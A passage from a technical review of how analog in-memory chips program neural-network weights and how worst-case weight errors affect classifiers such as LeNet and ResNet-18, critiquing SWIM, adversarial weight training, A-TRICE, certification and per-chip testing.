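A simple model shows why a narrower acceptance range takes longer to hit. Suppose each attempt leaves the device at a random value around its target, with a standard deviation of 0.1 steps. About 63% of attempts land within 0.09 steps of the target, so the controller needs 1.6 attempts on average. Only 12% land within 0.015 steps, which raises the average to 8.4. Once the range is this narrow, halving it doubles the number of attempts. Real controllers approach the target in small pulses, but a pulse larger than the acceptance range can overshoot it, so a narrower range needs more, smaller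 pulses.

The readings also have to become more precise. Averaging several readings reduces random read noise only by the square root of their number, so cutting the noise tenfold takes a hundred times as many readings.

Programming is slow even at the usual precision. Yan and colleagues, citing the experiment by Shim, Seo and Yu, report that writing a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 can take more than a week, or over 50 milliseconds per weight. If the time grew in proportion to the number of attempts, the tighter bound would take more than five weeks. The extra pulses also wear out the devices, which can get stuck at one level after too many writes.

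*Write or not* (2022) proposes a probabilistic rule for when to stop correcting a device, which reduces the work of correction. But if such a rule leaves some devices outside the threshold, the bound on weight errors no longer holds, and neither does a worst-case figure calculated from it.

### SWIM and selective verification

SWIM, short for selective write-verify, saves time by verifying only the weights that matter most. Yan and colleagues describe the procedure as follows:

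1. Program all the weights once, without verification.
2. Estimate how sensitive the loss is to an error in each weight, and sort the weights by sensitivity.
3. Write-verify the most sensitive 5%.
4. Measure the accuracy of the programmed network. If it is still too low, write-verify the next 5%, and continue until the accuracy is acceptable.

The second derivative of the loss with respect to a weight measures how sensitive the network is to errors in that weight. For a weight in the last layer, it equals the second derivative of the loss with respect to the output score, multiplied by the square of the weight's input. A single backward pass computes it for every weight, with about as much computation as an ordinary gradient. On LeNet, this measure had a correlation of 0.83 with the accuracy lost when random errors disturbed one weight at a time. The size of the weight predicted that loss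 of accuracy much less well.

With an initial error spread of 0.2, LeNet averaged 94.46% accuracy without verification, with a standard deviation of 2.16 points across simulated chips. SWIM raised the average to 98.12% and cut the standard deviation to 0.16 points, using a tenth of the write cycles of full verification. ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet lost less than 3 points of accuracy compared with full verification, also using a tenth of the cycles.

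*U-SWIM* (Yan, Hu and Shi, 2024) extends SWIM to devices whose middle levels are harder to program. It multiplies each weight's second derivative by that weight's expected squared error, which made programming up to seven times faster than with SWIM on such devices.

Qin and colleagues present SWIM as a remedy for rare, severe failures, but they report no worst-case accuracy for it. The smaller spread between chips suggests that SWIM helps chips with unusually bad random errors. But it can't help against the worst error pattern, because every pattern possible after full verification is also possible after SWIM's partial verification, along with many larger ones. Worst-case accuracy with SWIM is therefore no higher than with full verification.

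The derivation in *U-SWIM* also shows why the ranking suits average performance. It expands the loss into slope and curvature terms, then averages over random errors. The slope term disappears because the errors average zero, and the terms that combine the errors of two different weights disappear because the errors are independent. The errors in a harmful pattern have neither property. Yan and colleagues add that the combined terms are much smaller than the others anyway, but LeNet has about 105,000 times as many of them, and a chosen pattern can make them add up.

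Perhaps a designer could rank the weights by the gradient of the margins instead, and program the top ones more precisely. The gain would probably be modest, because the harm is spread over many weights. If the gradients follow a bell curve, the top 10% of weights account for only about 26% of the first-order damage, and removing 90% of that damage would require programming about the top 65% of weights with no error. Tightening every weight's bound from 0.03 to 0.003 would achieve the same reduction.

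Another option is in-situ training, in which the chip continues to train the network after programming. The network adapts to that chip's particular errors, so the method could in principle repair a harmful error pattern. In the SWIM simulations, it restored LeNet's full accuracy but took 32 times as many write cycles as full verification. ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet took 155 times as many, or roughly 1,550 writes per weight. The chip also needs extra circuits to calculate gradients. No one appears to have tested in-situ training on a chip that starts with a worst-case error pattern.

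### Training against the worst pattern

Adversarial weight training aims to make the network itself more tolerant of weight errors. It works like the noise-injection training described earlier (also called variation-aware training), but Yan and colleagues replace the random errors with the most harmful ones that a search can find for each mini-batch.

The table shows the average and standard deviation of worst-case accuracy, in percent, over three networks at a bound of 0.03. The 2022 and 2023 papers report consistent results for ordinary and adversarial training but not for variation-aware training.

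| Network and images | Ordinary | Variation-aware, 2022 | Variation-aware, 2023 | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 7.35 ± 3.70 | 18.58 ± 0.80 | 81.58 ± 0.80 | 98.26 ± 1.05 |
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 4.27 ± 0.33 | 63.71 ± 3.76 | 3.71 ± 3.76 | 67.09 ± 3.85 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 32.84 ± 17.20 | 2.84 ± 1.20 | 34.84 ± 13.20 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 3.57 ± 3.48 | 3.57 ± 3.48 | 7.41 ± 8.10 |

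Adversarial training almost solves the problem for LeNet, but ConvNet still loses nearly 20 points of accuracy, and ResNet-18 loses about 60 on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, the standard deviation is larger than the average, so the benefit varies widely between training runs.

The method also allows looser write-verify, raising the largest acceptable bound from 0.003 to 0.005 for ConvNet and from 0.005 to 0.008 for ResNet-18. Yan and colleagues describe this as a gain of about 1.7 times. In the simple programming model, ResNet-18 would then need 5.3 attempts per device instead of 8.4.

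This slightly overstates the gain, because adversarial training lowers accuracy even on a perfect chip, from 86.47% to 83.00% for ConvNet and from 95.60% to 93.41% for ResNet-18. At the looser bounds, worst-case accuracy is 80.71% for ConvNet and 90.40% for ResNet-18. These are 5.8 and 5.2 points below the ordinary networks' accuracy on a perfect chip, so both losses are just over the 5-point limit.

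The papers report no training times, but the search must make training much slower. If the search takes 20 gradient steps, as LWC's does for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, each training step takes about 21 times as long as usual, not counting the binary search for the constant c.

The accuracies may be optimistic for two reasons. First, Yan and colleagues test the networks with the same kind of search that they use in training. Training may make damaging errors harder for that search to find without making the network more tolerant of them, a problem called gradient masking. Second, training might enlarge the weights, which would make a fixed error of 0.03 relatively smaller. That would not help on a real chip, where the largest weight has to fit the device's range. Testing with different searches and comparing weight sizes before and after training would show how much of the gain is real.

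### Which variation-aware figures are right?

The two versions of the variation-aware results seem to be the same numbers with typing errors. The first two digits of the LeNet figure are swapped. The ConvNet and ResNet-18 figures are missing their first digit in the 2023 version, and a standard deviation of 17.20 has become 1.20. A new experiment would be unlikely to reproduce all the other digits.

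The text of both papers describes adversarial training as only slightly better than variation-aware training, but neither column fits that description throughout. The best match combines 81.58% for LeNet from the 2023 paper with 63.71% and 32.84% for the other two networks from the 2022 paper. If those figures are correct, training with random noise would bring most of the benefit of the adversarial search with less computation. The remaining differences on CIFAR-10 are no larger than the variation between training runs.

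But other results in the 2023 paper contradict the high figure for ConvNet. Yan and colleagues write that variation-aware training improved ConvNet by at most 10 points. Their comparison with TRICE, which trains with right-censored noise, implies that the network's worst-case accuracy was about 22% at a bound of 0.01. Any pattern of weight errors allowed at 0.01 is also allowed at 0.03, so the same network could not have a worst-case accuracy of 63.71% at 0.03. The low figure of 3.71% would fit these results well.

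The two experiments may have used different noise sizes or different searches. Without the original records, we can't tell whether variation-aware training raises ConvNet's accuracy to 64% or leaves it near 4%.

### Why did adversarial training fail for Tsai and colleagues?

Tsai and colleagues also tried adversarial weight training on their four-layer digit classifier, with a training limit of 0.01. Its accuracy under weight PGD was between 10% and 14% at every limit they tested, including the smallest, 0.001. With ordinary training, the same classifier was 70.32% accurate at 0.001.

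This pattern probably means that training failed and the network never learned to classify digits. A network that had learned to but tolerated errors poorly would do better at 0.001 than at 0.02, and this one did not. Its accuracy without weight errors would show whether training failed, but the paper does not report it.

Tsai and colleagues argue that the method is flawed in principle because training changes the weights to lower the loss while the search changes the same weights to raise it, and no one can solve the search exactly. But the LeNet result shows that a similar procedure can work. A likelier cause is that a limit of 0.01 was too harsh from the start. At a limit of 0.008, weight PGD already made the ordinary classifier give the same answer for every input, and gradients calculated in that state contain little information about how to tell digits apart. Several runs with a common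 penalty on large weights also failed to converge, so the set-up was fragile in other ways too. Starting with a small limit and raising it gradually might have avoided the problem.

Their own alternative needs no search. It adds two penalties to the training loss, one for the calculated limit on how far weight errors can change the gap between two classes and one for the size of the weights in each layer. An epoch took 6.69 seconds instead of 5.13, about 30% longer.

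The resulting digit classifier kept 80.3% accuracy at a limit of 0.001 and 50.2% at 0.005, compared with 19.01% for ordinary training at 0.005. Between limits of 0.008 and 0.02, its accuracy barely changed, from 39.87% to 39.57%. This is suspicious, because a limit two and a half times as large should normally allow the search to do more damage. Weight PGD may have got stuck, in which case a search based on the margin function could find a lower accuracy.

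On CIFAR-10, protecting a small convolutional network substantially lowered its accuracy without weight errors, from 58.73% to 42.71% for the best protected version. With worst-case weight errors limited to 0.001, that version had 38.68% accuracy, compared with 13.08% for the ordinary network.

*CorrectNet* also limits how much each layer magnifies errors, and adds small correcting layers that run on digital circuits. Each one uses the input and output of an original layer to estimate and remove the error. An automated search places them, within a limit of 1% to 3% extra weights. In the experiments, networks whose accuracy had fallen as low as 1.69% recovered to more than 95% of their original accuracy. But the correcting layers were trained and tested only on random errors. A worst-case search could calculate gradients through these layers to find errors they handle badly.

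### A-TRICE

A-TRICE combines adversarial training with TRICE. For every mini-batch, Yan and colleagues do the following:

1. Calculate the gradient of the margin function at the clean weights, and move every weight by one fixed step in the harmful direction.
2. Calculate the ordinary loss of this shifted network, loss_p.
3. Return to the clean weights, add right-censored random noise, and calculate the loss again, loss_n.
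4. Update the clean weights to reduce (1 − α) × loss_n + α × loss_p, where α sets the balance between the two.

This takes about three times as much computation as ordinary training, but much less than running a full search at every step. The printed algorithm repeats the sign error in the margin function.

Across all bounds, A-TRICE raised worst-case accuracy over variation-aware training by up to 30 points for LeNet, 33 for ConvNet and 31 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The table gives ConvNet's worst-case accuracy in percent, assuming the paper's labels are ten times the actual bound.

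| Bound | Ordinary | TRICE | A-TRICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.93 | 84.52 | 84.17 |
| 0.01 | 12.20 | 34.16 | 56.05 |
| 0.02 | 3.34 | 8.86 | 16.05 |
| 0.03 | 1.51 | 4.30 | 10.13 |
| 0.04 | 0.68 | 2.85 | 10.74 |

The gain is large at 0.01, but 56% accuracy is still too low for a safety-critical product. At 0.03 the network does no better than guessing. Accuracy rises slightly at 0.04, which can't be the true worst case if both rows describe the same network, so the search probably missed a more harmful pattern there.

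Yan and colleagues did not compare A-TRICE with adversarial training on its own, because they regard adversarial training as the special case of A-TRICE where α = 1. The comparison is still needed, since the best value of α could be 1. The two methods are also not quite the same even then, because A-TRICE takes a single step in the harmful direction, while their version of adversarial training runs the LWC search for every mini-batch.

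The same paper's figures for both methods favour plain adversarial training. At a bound of 0.03, it left ConvNet with 67.09% accuracy, while A-TRICE left it with 10.13%. But the two tables may come from different searches. The ordinary network's 1.51% in the A-TRICE table matches the F-LWC result, whereas the 67.09% appears to come from LWC, which did less damage to ConvNet. Running both searches on both networks would settle the comparison, and until someone does, the paper's conclusion that A-TRICE is far more effective than all the alternatives lacks support.

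### Can anyone prove that a network is safe?

A certificate proves that no error pattern within the bound can change the network's answer for a given image; a search cannot prove this.

The layer-by-layer limit that Tsai and colleagues derived, described earlier, can certify a network against weight errors. It is quick to calculate but very loose. Tsai and colleagues mention an earlier certification method, by Weng and colleagues (2020), which needs an additional optimisation step and more computation.

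The limit on how much weight errors can change the gap between two classes is loose, as the digit classifier of Tsai and colleagues shows. The classifier has about 111,000 weights in four layers. If the weights have the sizes that the He initialisation rule gives, and an image's pixel values add up to 100, the limit allows an error of just 0.0001 in each first-layer weight to change the gap by about 10 points. An error of 0.03 raises this to about 3,000 points, far more than any plausible lead of one class over another. Tsai and colleagues use the limit as a penalty in training, and measure the result with weight PGD instead of counting how many images they can certify.

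LWC found a single pattern of weight errors within the 0.03 bound that makes an ordinary ResNet-18 misclassify every CIFAR-10 test image. No method of proof, however good, can correctly certify any of those images unless the designer first makes the network more tolerant or tightens the bound. For the adversarially trained ResNet-18, the searches already show that at most about 35% of images could be certified.

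No one appears to have certified a network of ResNet-18's size against errors of 0.03 in every weight. The 2025 work on majority votes mentioned earlier covers random weight noise, where a guarantee is easier to prove because it only has to hold with high probability.

Software mistakes can produce a false certificate even when the underlying theory is sound. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) describes a certifier for small changes to the input, and shows that earlier programs could certify answers that were not robust, a flaw someone could exploit. Part of the problem was power iteration, a standard way to estimate how much a layer magnifies its input. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so a program that stops early underestimates the magnification. Tobler and colleagues wrote their certifier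 in Dafny, a programming language that lets a computer check the proof that the code is correct. Certificates for weight errors would need the same care, and would also have to account for the chip's converters and read noise.

### Testing every chip

A manufacturer that can measure how a chip's actual errors affect accuracy doesn't need to consider every possible error pattern. Yan and colleagues recommend testing every chip, and SWIM already does this because it measures accuracy after each group of weights.

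Testing takes little time compared with the other protections. Reading a device is much faster than writing it, so Yan and colleagues treat the time for an accuracy test as negligible next to write-verify. A small set of images is enough to reveal a collapse, but detecting smaller losses takes more images. If a chip's true accuracy is 98%, the measured accuracy is typically off by about 0.4 percentage points with 1,000 test images and about 0.14 with 10,000.

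Reprogramming a failed chip can help identify why it failed. Each programming produces new cycle-to-cycle errors, so a chip that failed by chance will probably pass the second time. Repeated failures suggest a fault in the converters or the layout, which may affect other chips from the same batch.

A chip with high overall accuracy can still have serious faults. If stop signs make up 1% of a car camera's test images, a chip that misreads all of them loses only 1 percentage point of accuracy. The manufacturer should therefore check each class separately, with enough images of the rare but important ones. The test should also cover the temperatures at which the chip will operate, though none of these checks would reveal a backdoor.

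Passing a test shows only that the chip worked on the day of the test. Drift slowly changes the pattern of weight errors into an untested one, and someone with access to the programming controller could also change the weights after the chip leaves the factory.

Repeating the test during use would reveal either problem once accuracy drops. A thousand CIFAR-10 images take about 3 megabytes, so a device could store them and test itself whenever it starts. The stored images and expected answers would also need protection, because an attacker who can replace them can make a ruined network pass. If drift caused the failure, the device can reprogram its weights from a digital copy. The new weights will have new errors, so the device has to run the test again.
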